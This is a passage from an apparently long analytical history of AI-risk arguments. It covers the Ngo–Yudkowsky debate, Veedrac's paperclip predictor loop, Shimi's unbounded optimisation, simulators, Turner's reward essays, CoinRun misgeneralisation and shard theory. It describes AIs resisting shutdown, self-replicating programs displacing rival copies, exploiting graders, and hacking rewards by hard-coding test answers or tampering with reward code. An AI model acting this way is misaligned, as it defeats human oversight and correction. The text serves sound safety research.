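But faithful machines would not always be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, each with a separate group of shareholders. Each firm can build a plant that earns its shareholders £1 million and does £10 million of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000 groups. A firm's own shareholders bear only £10,000 of the damage from its plant, so an AI that faithfully serves them builds it. When every firm has done so, each group has gained £1 million and lost £10 million. To avoid this, the shareholders would need a rule that binds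 all the firms, so the danger depends on whether they can agree on one.

Critch thought the structural explanation and the one about agents were both useful, as biology and chemistry are for describing the human body. The explanation about agents suggests giving each system a strong preference against harming humanity, while the structural one suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Another of his stories shows why reducing that pressure may matter. Two countries set their detection systems to answer an attack with all-out retaliation, and one system malfunctions. Putting officers in charge of the response changes little if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Better detectors would help, but so would ending the countries' reliance on threats to deter each other.

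One reader asked for a thorough study of a single real process of this kind, with evidence that it exists and an explanation of what causes it. The request was fair, because Critch's stories show that different sequences of events can lead to the same outcome, but they don't show how strongly any real economy tends towards it.

### The plan or the planner

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in a series of online conversations moderated by Nate Soares. Yudkowsky expected that once someone built a dangerously capable AI, others would do the same within three months to two years. He thought the first developer would therefore have to use its AI for something drastic enough to stop the others. His stock example, which he said he did not intend to carry out, was to build tiny machines that would melt the chips AI systems run on. Ngo thought it might be enough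 to do alignment research with AIs that understood the world better than people do but were much less agentic.

Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, does impressive work without searching for ways to reach a goal, and he asked why a planning system could not produce plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky answered that a plan is a path to an outcome, so a system that picks plans because they would work is selecting for outcomes, however it does so internally. He suggested picturing a paperclip maximiser as a faulty time machine, much like his Outcome Pump, that happens to produce outputs leading to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search for ways to get more paperclips may find it.

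Yudkowsky called this selection by outcome "consequentialism", a use of the word unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. He thought consequentialism was a feature of the work to be done, and that it made little difference what kind of system did it.

Soares illustrated the point with a plan for a start-up that would make whoever followed it rich and admired. An ordinary plan of this sort fails when a strong competitor appears, so one that almost always succeeds must include ways of dealing with competitors, perhaps by finding and exploiting their weaknesses. Its ability to stay on course whatever gets in the way makes it frightening, whether it came from a person, a machine or nowhere at all. Soares compared such a plan to a laser because all its parts work towards the same end, whereas a plan that loses fruit in a circle of trades, as in a money pump, works against itself.

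The comparison also explains why Yudkowsky expected trouble with off switches. An operator who tries to stop an AI is one more obstacle to its plan, and people want the plan to overcome every obstacle except that one. Yudkowsky and Soares both held that people could build almost any exception into a mind if they understood minds well enough, but that ordinary training would not provide it and there might be too little time to learn how. Their argument is therefore about what happens by default. It is stronger for plans that must survive determined opposition than for plans in general, since many useful plans, such as a design for a bridge, work without any defence against being cancelled.

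Ngo then proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it outputs a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation, whether or not the situation is real. Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He said that if someone described the actual world to it, the planner would produce the same dangerous plans without any internal change. Soares pointed out that it would still only describe a plan, while an agent would carry it out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but thought a single line of code could remove it.

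Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 per cent spent on how to kill the operators would be lethal, and that the system would not separate its good work from its bad, because it would treat both as steps towards the outcome. He added that a perfectly safe planner is easy to write, since a one-line program can print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He said the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find, and that if a plan were easy to find, people would wonder why they had not already carried it out.

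*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later discussion of the debate, states the conclusion most directly. A speaker called John says the problem lies in the "raw difficulty of the search", and that it is a mistake to locate it in the AI that decides and acts. On this view, an oracle that only writes plans has the same problem as an agent.

In a written reply later that month, Ngo observed that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. If this pattern continued, he argued, AIs might do valuable research long before they could search widely enough to consider taking over. He also said that Yudkowsky relied too much on one very abstract idea, which fits humans poorly even though they are the most capable planners known. For example, how far a person pursues long-term goals depends a good deal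 on the culture they grew up in.

Yudkowsky conceded that people could plausibly build a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic, because the theorems need not concern the physical world. He doubted only that proving theorems would be enough to save the world. This narrows the disagreement to hard tasks that involve people and things. Ngo later asked why danger should begin at the level of difficulty Yudkowsky had in mind, rather than with tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. The theory offers no way to calculate the answer, so developers can't use it to determine which plans they may safely ask for.

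Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of these replies as his main argument, since he was only answering the points on which Ngo disagreed. Another participant in the wider discussion thought the talk of plans understated the problem, because in practice people would hand the work to autonomous agents.

The blogger Scott Alexander brought the debate to a larger audience in 2022. He presented it as a dispute about tool AI, and found Drexler's case for tools less convincing after reading Yudkowsky. Alexander imagined a text predictor like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but infinitely good at prediction. Given the opening of a paper that solves alignment, it would write the rest. It would also correctly continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation. He reasoned that it must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and that model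 would lack only a connection to the outside world.

Alexander found this less alarming than an AI trying to make the connection for itself, though he worried that training might make it by accident. He was persuaded that an oracle could turn into an agent, but couldn't say whether the chance was 50 or 99 per cent.

### Veedrac's argument in steps

Alexander had explained in passing that both debaters used "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". Veedrac wrote *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* in response, because this definition seemed to miss that a system might choose its answers for their results without being agent-like.

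The story begins with a developer who has read the arguments about AI risk and taken precautions. The system is a text predictor without wants or lasting memory, limited to the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought at a time. It doesn't represent itself as a particular machine in the real world, and it treats fact and fiction alike. The developer needs paperclips and asks for the best way to get a lot of them by tomorrow, and the system recommends two online shops.

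The developer asks for a better way, and this time gets a program a few lines long. The program prompts the same system for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The suggestion is innocent, because the system has been told that it is a language model, and a helpful expert might well suggest using a language model to try many ideas at once. The command for calling the system is a guess, because the system has no information about how anyone runs it. The developer reads the program, decides not to run it, and buys the paperclips online.

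Veedrac then considers what else might have happened. The program might have crashed, or sent thousands of emails and placed a dozen orders. Or one of the many calls to the system might have returned text saying that the effort was badly coordinated and proposing to keep track of the time. To do this, the next call would have to rewrite the program that had started it. Later versions might spread to other computers, store their results in a shared database and shut down less organised copies. The programs around the predictor would then have become a powerful system for obtaining paperclips, even though the predictor itself was no cleverer than before.

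The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Training can make a system very good at answering questions without giving it goals of its own.
2. For some requests, the most effective answers are dangerous if someone carries them out.
3. A system that is good enough at answering will find and give some of those answers, without any motive to cause harm.
4. Someone will carry out at least one of them.
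5. A simple program that repeatedly calls such a system and acts on its answers can be enough to create a powerful agent.

Therefore, a system without goals can lead to a catastrophe.

### Testing the premises

Researchers who worry about mesa-optimisers would question the first premise, since training might produce hidden goals. Hidden goals would make the system more dangerous, so assuming there are none does not weaken Veedrac's argument. The argument has a subtler difficulty. The system has no goals of its own in the story, but its skill comes from modelling people who have them. The predictor imitates a helpful agent, and Veedrac explains the program partly by what such an agent would know and suggest. Veedrac also concedes that the answer contained some "core shards of consequentialism", because the system took account of what the program would do.

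The second premise started a long exchange in the comments, where a reader pointed out that most highly optimised results are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom, for example, produces a number on a piece of paper. Veedrac agreed about the wood, but said the measurement was harmless because the task was narrow. A method for solving equations and a dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram are safe for the same reason. But a baseball made to travel as fast as physically possible would be dangerous, because it would also release an extreme amount of radiation.

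The same reader then argued that optimisation is dangerous in general because human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow limits. An extreme result in one respect probably requires a world unlike the present one, and most such worlds would kill us. This resembles the claim that most possible goals are dangerous, and Garfinkel's example of aeroplane windows is a good answer to both. A search does not pick worlds at random, and one can make a very accurate dumpling without changing the atmosphere. The premise is true of some broad requests with large effects. That is all the argument needs, but it does not show that strong optimisation is dangerous in general.

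The third premise is the weakest. The predictor was trained to continue ordinary text and then to give answers that people found helpful, not to maximise paperclips, and by that standard the two online shops were an excellent reply. Veedrac acknowledges that nothing optimised the model to give answers so much better than those it was trained on, but argues that its general skill enables it to give them. That may be so, but skill at predicting what people write could also level off near what people know. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on ordinary answers leads to extraordinary ones.

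The word "optimality" obscures this gap because it covers several mechanisms. It can refer to the training that selected the model, the quality of a single answer, the effectiveness of the plan in that answer, or the competition among programs after someone runs the code. One reader defined an optimal system broadly enough to include both a nuclear bomb, which people optimised while designing it, and a procedure that optimises while it runs. The different mechanisms call for different precautions. Developers can change the training, check the answers, or prevent a program from starting copies of itself, but an argument for one precaution does not necessarily support the others.

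The developer's refusal to run the code bears on the fourth premise. Veedrac admits that leaving the code alone would probably not be so easy if an intelligent agent were trying to get it run. The predictor didn't try to persuade anyone, and the developer moved on to the next task. In this case, the lack of goals did make the system safer, because the system had no reason to undermine the developer's decision.

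The protection this gives depends on who decides and what they can see. This developer was careful, and the program was short enough to read. If 10,000 people received similar programs and one in a thousand ran theirs, about ten people would still run them. A longer plan might hide its danger from a careful reader, as Yudkowsky had argued against Karnofsky in 2012. Companies also had commercial reasons to remove the human decision, and those that later deployed AI agents often removed it.

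Veedrac adds further exchanges to show that forbidding one route opens another. If the developer forbids the system to call itself, it recommends calling a different model. If it may only advise on a paperclip factory, it helps to invent self-replicating machines that anyone could misuse. If it may only improve existing technology, computers get better and somebody else builds a dangerous AI. The later examples are less persuasive. Faster computers make dangerous AI easier to build whether a machine or an engineer designed them, so the last example is about technological progress and has little to do with systems that lack goals.

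To support the fifth premise, Veedrac separates the part of the system that acts from the part that supplies answers. The part that acts can be a few badly written scripts, provided it keeps drawing on very good answers. In the comments, Veedrac noted that being an agent does not make a dog dangerous. On this view, agency puts power to use but does not supply it. This is plausible when the scripts repeatedly call a system that can do almost anything. With a weaker system, errors build up from one call to the next, and Veedrac's first guess was that the paperclip program would crash.

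The sharpest critic in the comments praised Veedrac for writing the idea down but objected to the whole approach, which they thought started from an intuition and presented it as an argument. The critic blamed the readers who voted for the essay more than Veedrac, and said that a claim such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" (that is, independent of it) is plainly false under any reasonable definition of the two terms. The phrase appears in a reader's summary of the essay, but not in the essay itself.

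The critic is right that agency and optimisation power are not independent. Optimisation power means hitting small targets reliably, and a system that notices obstacles and changes its plans can hit a smaller target from more starting points than one that follows a fixed list of instructions. Other readers went further and took agency to be nothing more than optimisation that holds together over time. But Veedrac's argument requires only that a system with little agency could give answers good enough to be dangerous. A strong correlation between the two does not rule this out, just as some tall people weigh very little even though height and weight are strongly related.

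Veedrac acknowledged drawing on Yudkowsky's burning building, but Yudkowsky's account concerns a search through possible futures. In Veedrac's story the predictor need not search, because the searching happens earlier, during training, and later, when the programs run. This makes the argument relevant to systems that Hubinger and colleagues would not have called optimisers. It also leaves more to prove, because it is easy to see why a search for the best plan might return an extreme one, but not why a trained habit of giving good answers would.

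### Unbounded atomic optimisation

By the summer of 2022 there were many rival accounts of how AI might end in disaster. Adam Shimi, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture and had reviewed the literature on goal-directedness the year before, looked for what they had in common. His answer, in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), was "unbounded atomic optimization".

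Optimisation means pushing the world towards a given set of states, a definition Shimi adapted from Flint. Hitting a smaller or more distant target takes more optimisation, as does hitting it more reliably or keeping the world there afterwards. Unbounded means finite but without a known limit. Even emperors with absolute power have limits, since none has escaped death or imposed his will for thousands of years. Atomic means that nobody can in practice interrupt the process before it finishes. The term comes from computing, where an atomic operation appears to other programs as either not yet begun or already complete.

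Shimi claimed that almost any story of AI disaster would still work if you replaced its mechanism with unbounded atomic optimisation. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody can interrupt the AI because it improves and acts too fast. In Christiano's and Critch's, events move slowly enough to follow, but stopping them would require companies or countries to agree when they have strong reasons not to. Shimi added that people might also fail to step in because competition rewards developers for deploying systems they don't understand.

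He found that some people who had dismissed AI risk because a sudden jump in ability seemed far-fetched accepted the risk when he described a scenario like Critch's. The chance that at least one of several scenarios happens is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. If a sudden jump has a 5 per cent chance and a failure of coordination has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is between 10 and 15 per cent.

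The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if each scenario has a real chance of happening independently of the others. All of them depend on people being unable to intervene. If people can intervene, every scenario fails, however many there are.

Shimi then asked what else a disaster requires, and examined two kinds of target. The first is modest but loose, so it includes many outcomes that nobody wants. "Make me rich" might become "make my bank balance a ten-digit number", which could be true after the owner's death. The second is a modest target that the optimiser must be nearly certain of reaching and maintaining. An optimiser can produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current output by Shimi's figure, without taking over the planet. But if it must also be nearly certain of doing so every year, any further effort goes into guarantees, such as rebuilding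 the world so that nothing can interfere with making paperclips. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has the same problem, and Shimi's version extends it to processes that are not agents.

The other kind of target is the maximum of some utility function. Shimi thought such a target would lead to disaster only if two conditions held. The outcomes people had in mind must score far below the maximum, and there must be some reachable score above which every outcome is terrible. Suppose a factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible while picturing 20 billion a year, and that above a thousand trillion the factories would take up all the farmland. A weak optimiser might only reach 30 billion, which would please the owner. A strong enough one would exceed a thousand trillion. The conditions are useful because people can check whether they hold for a particular target and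 try to change the target.

However, the definition of "unbounded" does not fully support this reasoning, because it describes only what people know about a process's limit. A process with no known limit may still have one, and it may lie well below the point where the outcomes become terrible. Without an estimate of the limit, the argument is a reason for caution, but not grounds for predicting a disaster.

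Shimi also used interruption to distinguish AI alignment from the older problems of governing a society or a company. Laws and incentives are flawed targets too, and people may push hard on them, but usually slowly enough for others to see what is going wrong. Cathedral builders, similarly, could watch cracks appear over decades and repair them.

Shimi called his abstraction a productive mistake and acknowledged the flaw, which is that it mostly assumes the problem is hard. Some researchers expected each generation of AI to be only slightly stronger than the one before, which would give people time to adapt and make the optimisation interruptible. Shimi suspected them of wishful thinking but did not refute them. His definition describes the hardest case for alignment well, but it is not evidence that people will face that case.

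### What follows for systems without goals

The claim that a system is safe because it has no goals fails if its outputs could credibly lead to serious harm without it ever pursuing a goal of its own. Veedrac describes one way this could happen, though the argument is weak where it requires ordinary training to produce extraordinary answers. Yudkowsky's point about plans also supports the conclusion, since a plan that can overcome opposition will do so for whoever follows it. A developer who has shown that a model has no goals therefore still has to ask what its answers could do and who will act on them.

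The case that optimisation is the danger does not show that agency hardly matters. Yudkowsky accepted that a planner without a stake in the real world would be less dangerous, and the developer in Veedrac's example stayed safe because nothing was working to change the decision.

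## 2022 to 2024: the objection that trained models may not optimise for anything

Veedrac's story depended on a predictor that could find extraordinary answers without having a goal, and Yudkowsky's argument depended on a search strong enough to find plans that survive opposition. From 2022, several researchers questioned whether the networks developers were actually training did either of these things. A network might only have learned a very large stock of ways to respond to what it encounters, without having a goal or running a search. Language models made this idea hard to ignore, because they could hold a conversation and write working programs even though most of their training had only taught them to predict text.

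### Predictors and the characters they produce

A language model such as GPT-3 takes in part of a document and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in the document. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

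In September 2022, a researcher who writes as janus argued in an essay called *Simulators* that the old categories of AI did not fit models like GPT. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, these categories included agents, oracles and the genie, which carries out an order and then waits for the next one. Janus thought that GPT could imitate all of these but was none of them, and proposed calling it a "simulator".

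Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern how a person moves and how a rock falls but have no goals for either. The model can write a scene in which a smuggler plots to cross a border and a guard plots to stop him. The same network produces both characters, so it makes little sense to ask which of them it sides with, and both disappear if the scene changes. Janus points out that earlier writing on AI risk had assumed that the trained system and the agent were the same thing.

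Better prediction doesn't necessarily make the characters better at getting what they want. Most of the people whose words are in the training data are forgetful, inconsistent or wrong, and a model that made them all brilliant would predict the data badly. Uncertainty shows the difference too. Suppose that the villain's plan fails in 70 per cent of stories that begin in a certain way. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gives "fails" a probability of 0.7 and "succeeds" 0.3, its average penalty is

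−0.7 × ln(0.7) − 0.3 × ln(0.3) = 0.61

If the model puts 0.99 on the likelier word, the average penalty rises to 1.39. Training therefore rewards it for matching the actual probabilities, whereas an expected utility maximiser would choose the likelier outcome.

Janus also argued that this kind of training gives such a model no incentive to make the world more predictable. The next piece of text comes from the document whatever the model predicts, so training would not reward a model for steering conversations towards easy topics.

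This is a strong argument against treating the predictor itself as an agent with a hidden goal of predicting well. It is less reassuring about what the predictor might write. Janus accepted that a model could simulate an agent with any goal, at any level of skill within the model's abilities, and cited Veedrac's point that a model's output can have deadly consequences even if the model does not care about them. The argument also assumes that the network has learned only to predict.

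### What reward does to a network

Developers usually train a language model further with rewards, and many researchers expected reward to produce the dangerous kind of agent. They thought a sufficiently clever system would want its reward and might seize control of whatever supplied it. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this confuses what training does with what the trained system wants. Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, said he had once made this mistake himself.

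His argument concerns a family of methods called policy gradients. In the simplest of them, the system acts, receives a reward, and undergoes an update that can be written roughly as

change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

A reward of 2 changes the network twice as much as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Reward appears only in the update, so the network doesn't need to receive the number as an input or represent it at all. Turner says reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

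When someone eats pizza with friends after work, the taste triggers a reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". People mostly think about the pizza rather than the reward, but if the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and the person might eventually have come to live for reward.

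In Turner's AI example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, probably something about rubbish and bins. Later the robot becomes clever enough to realise that if it pressed the button, its own future behaviour would change. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that cared about the button would clear up less. Omohundro had listed the protection of one's goals among the dangerous drives, but Turner uses the same drive to explain why a system would not become obsessed with reward.

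Turner answers two counterarguments. The first is that training selects systems for high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally hard for anything that accompanied reward, such as the colour of the doors in the earlier maze example, and that evolution did not make reproduction people's main aim either. The second relies on theorems that certain learning methods must end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. These theorems assume that the learner explores every option thoroughly. If they applied to people, Turner says, anyone's brain would eventually force them to cross the world for cocaine.

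He made some awkward concessions. He thought that most people, offered the pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure. He also limited the claim to systems like those above, since a planner designed to predict and maximise its reward would obviously optimise for it. One critic called the remaining class of systems narrow and largely obsolete.

The essay's argument is compatible with trained models being agents. A very capable robot that cared only about tidying would have Omohundro's reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on. Turner's argument therefore supports the claim that a developer can't infer a system's goal from its reward function, but it doesn't show that the system will have no goal.

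### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues provided evidence on this point in their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents ignored the coin noticeably less often when its position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

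In another of their games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so agents did best by picking up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

The rewards in these experiments were correct, but the agents still learned something else that had coincided with reward during training. This supports Turner's reply to the selection argument and provides a working example of Hubinger and colleagues' worry about learned objectives. It is harder to say whether the CoinRun agent had a goal. It may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may just have had a strong habit of moving right, and both would look much the same on the screen. The experiment also could not show whether a system that understood what reward was would come to pursue it, because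 these small networks received only images of the game.

### Searching now or having learned already

Part of the confusion came from using "optimise" for two different ways of solving a problem. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), written at Conjecture, separates them. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation when it meets it. An amortised optimiser learns from many earlier situations what good responses look like, then produces one without working it out afresh.

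A traditional chess engine is a direct optimiser. It searches through its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. Looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million. With more computing time, the engine can search deeper and may find a brilliant move that no one has ever played.

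One could instead train a network on millions of positions paired with good moves. Shown a new position, the network runs once and names a move, as a strong player does at a glance. If s is a position and a is a move, the difference is

direct: for each new s, search for the a with the highest score

amortised: choose parameters φ once, so that f(s, φ) gives good moves on the training positions, then play f(s, φ)

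The word "amortised" comes from spreading a cost over time. Suppose that training the network takes a million units of computing and applying it to a position takes 1 unit, while searching takes 1,001 units per position. After 1,000 positions the two methods have used the same amount of computing, and from then on the network uses less in total.

Direct and amortised optimisers also fail in different ways. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can do something unlike anything it has done before, which is why Millidge associates it with Yudkowsky's picture of AI. An amortised optimiser depends on how well it generalises from its data. With unlimited computing power, the chess engine would play perfectly, while the network would perfectly model the moves in its training set and so play like a club player if those moves came from club players.

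This bears on the weakest step in Veedrac's argument, the one from ordinary training to extraordinary answers. Millidge imagines someone asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contain no such textbook but plenty of speculation about one, so a better model would imitate people speculating more faithfully. The safety of such a system depends heavily on the choice of data, and more computing power might make it safer if the data contain little dangerous behaviour.

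Millidge was very unsure, but expected advanced AI to combine amortised optimisation with planning, and to be mostly amortised because that takes much less computation. People also use both methods. They rely on habit when they are tired or the task is familiar, and plan when a problem is new and matters to them. The Go program AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that proposed moves and evaluated positions.

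A network trained to give quick answers may also contain a search, which would make it a mesa-optimiser. Millidge thought a search would be hard to fit inside a single run of the network, since tree search needs repeated steps and a run has a fixed length. One commenter replied that nobody knows enough about what these networks can compute to rule it out. Search could also extend over several runs if the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Millidge regarded prompting a language model to reason step by step as a basic version of this.

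### Shards

If reward strengthens whatever led to it, a trained system may end up with many small motives. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and certain situations activate. For example, a friend's smile rewards a person for telling a joke, and over time this produces a "friendship shard", which is active when friends are around.

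David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) follows the process from infancy. A baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on its tongue. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the brain had just been doing, including reaching for a bright red disc. The next time the baby sees a red disc, it is more likely to reach for it, and if crying once brought the lollipop closer, it is more likely to cry too. The brain's reward system is crude and strengthens many things at once, so a child picks up many motives that happened to go with reward.

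In an adult, the larger shards can plan, and they compete. Udell imagines someone who turns down the best law school that accepted them because they fear it would make them more selfish. This is puzzling if the person is simply an agent with a fixed utility function, since the money they could earn would help with almost everything else they want. In shard theory, the person's other motives combine to avoid a place that would keep strengthening the selfish one. The same reasoning explains why most people avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it would be. A drinker who stays away from bars for weeks and then binges after walking into one has a shard that is inactive until something triggers it.

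Udell concluded that partial success at alignment would be worth having. If training instils some human values along with many strange ones, the human values might later bargain for a share of influence over what the system does. This hope depends on the right shards surviving the bargaining, and a small share of influence might have no effect.

Udell also thought the theory would probably not work out, and identified a gap in it. People get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, even though the crude reward system that is supposed to teach them this does not become more sophisticated. Other readers complained that most of what was true in shard theory was already in the literature under different names, or asked how one would find a shard in a network and count its neurons. The theory describes habits and temptations persuasively, but in 2022 nobody could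 yet use it to predict which shards a given course of training would produce.

### A child who wants good marks

Turner also used this picture to criticise a common approach to safe AI, in which one part of a system proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) describe a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard or about plans she would judge to be hard-working. At first both versions of the boy do their homework.

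The second boy then notices what sways his mother's judgement. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly better marks to plans that involve the gym. Once he is far more intelligent than she is, he may find that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He has no interest in working hard, so he writes the scribbles. The first boy doesn't look for such tricks, because fooling his mother would not get any work done.

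Searching all possible plans for the highest-scoring one has the same effect, since it also finds the plans whose scores are most mistaken. Garrabrant and others had described this problem as a failure of proxies. Turner and Baker added that simplifying the goal hardly helps. They argued that a grader for "move a single strawberry" would be as easy to fool as a grader for human happiness, so the problem must come from the design and not from the complexity of human values. They doubted that quantilizers would fix the design, because nobody knew which base distribution of plans would contain enough good ones.

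A sequel, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022), describes how the first boy might think. His friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that he will daydream about it during maths, notices that this conflicts with working hard, and looks for an excuse to leave the conversation. He has made a plan and carried it out, but he considered only a few options and never tried to maximise his own rating of them. Turner concludes that planning is different from searching for whatever plan would get the highest rating.

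Critics doubted that the difference was so large. One argued that considering three plans instead of a million provides little safety in itself, because something must have selected those three. Another thought that people do choose plans by how well some part of the brain rates them. Wei Dai pointed out that people search only a little and still quite often invent or fall for cults and crazy ideologies, and suggested that a society of AIs that did as much thinking as a human society might do the same. Dai also expected that systems that searched harder would outcompete those that searched less. Turner replied that a sensible agent would avoid wasting effort on plans that would fool it, though he conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

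Dai also asked how the mother was supposed to produce the first boy. Turner suggested giving him sweets and praise when he worked hard, and admitted that he didn't know how to do it perfectly. The story's main weakness is that these rewards could produce either boy, because the mother gives them when she is pleased. Similarly, the training in CoinRun fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. The argument gives developers a good reason not to aim for the second boy, but they may still train a model like him.

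### Which kind of goal-directedness?

The replies to this objection concerned how much goal-directedness the case for AI risk needs. Grace had argued in 2021 that coherence arguments imply some force towards goal-directedness. In 2022 she pointed out that the term covers very different things, and that the kind the market favours may not be the kind the risk argument requires. A firm might pay for an AI that chases unpaid invoices, tries a phone call when emails fail, and keeps going until the customer pays. That system is goal-directed in a useful sense, but it doesn't follow that it would try to maximise the number of paid invoices in the universe, or that it would resist the firm's decision to replace it.

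John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) gives a reason to expect something more general than a bundle of habits. It describes general-purpose search, a process that can take in a wide range of problems and solve them. A route-finder is a small example, as it can plan a route between any two places. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is another problem of the same type.

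Like Hubinger and colleagues, Wentworth argued that varied tasks and training's bias towards simple solutions favour such a process. People planning a difficult project spend most of their time breaking it into parts and working out what limits each one. He expected a trained network to do something similar rather than try every option.

Wentworth's argument is stronger against a purely amortised picture of AI than against Turner. The boy in Turner's story also has general planning machinery, which several of his motives can use. A system may be able to search for almost anything without always searching for the same thing. The argument gives reason to think a powerful planner is more likely, but it doesn't establish what will direct that planner.

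Wei Dai replied by considering how a system with many motives would think about itself. If an AI cares about both dogs and diamonds, and thoughts of dogs keep interrupting its work on diamonds, it could have more of both if the interruptions stopped. Turner agreed that, given time and the ability to change themselves, many such systems would settle into something like maximising expected utility. Dai thought the best guess was that a mature intelligence would be a goal-directed optimiser, because that was the only known arrangement of motives that came close to surviving the agent's own scrutiny.

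Turner and Dai disagreed about how much this mattered. Turner said that the AI would choose a utility function to suit the motives it already had, and would reject one that led to a universe tiled with tiny dogs and diamonds. Dai replied that the AI's shards might choose badly, that a function that suited them might not suit us, and that competition could force the choice too early. Turner's defence does not cover any of these cases very well. But Dai's best guess was about a distant end point, and it gives little information about the systems developers will have to manage before then.

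In 2023, Carlsmith distinguished clean from messy goal-directedness. A clean system has an identifiable goal in one place and separate machinery for achieving it, so one could in principle swap the goal and keep the machinery. In a messy system, goals, habits and skills are tangled together, as they are in people. Shard theory and Millidge's account of mixed systems both describe the messy kind. Messiness weakens arguments that assume a separate goal component, such as the claim that training could easily give a system any goal. But a messy system can still be dangerous, just as a politician with mixed motives and bad habits can still spend thirty years working towards the presidency and remove many rivals in the process.

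### What later reinforcement learning changed

In 2022 the most striking language models got most of their abilities from learning to predict text. Developers then relied increasingly on reinforcement learning and trained models to work through long problems before answering. This change challenged the simulator argument most. Janus had said that a predictor is not rewarded for influencing what comes next, but a model rewarded at the end of a hundred steps can get much more reward by choosing the earlier steps well. Models that write out and revise their reasoning also solve more of a problem while in use. This makes them more like Millidge's direct optimisers, though what they write still draws on a great deal of amortised knowledge.

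Turner gave up his argument that a system would not know about reward early in training, and so could not be thinking about it when the first updates shaped its motives. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. In a later reassessment of the essay, Turner says he didn't understand this in 2022. He adds that models have also read that clever AIs always seek reward, and may come to behave that way themselves.

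Turner still held that reward is not the target, because people use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. In the first, a model earns reward by an unintended route. For example, when asked to write a function, it may instead write down the answers that the tests expect. In the second, a model seeks the reward itself, by tampering with the program that computes it or by preferring a higher reward to a finished task. Turner accepted that the first happens often and predicted that ordinary training would not produce the second. He would count a system as a counterexample only if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied situations, and tried to influence the reward signal, without anyone having told it or specifically trained it to. Later experiments tested for reward-seeking more directly.

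That is a demanding standard, and a system could cause a lot of trouble without meeting it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the exploitation of flawed rewards as a systemic weakness of training from human feedback and related methods. One reader of Turner's reassessment asked why the distinction should matter, since a model in use usually has no reward signal to tamper with. Another answered that it changes the remedy. If a system wants its reward, developers should above all protect the mechanism that supplies it, and can worry less about it having picked up an unrelated goal. If it has instead learned to satisfy tests by whatever means worked before, they need better tests and still have to find out what else it has learned.

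## 2022 to 2026: experiments on what stronger optimisation does

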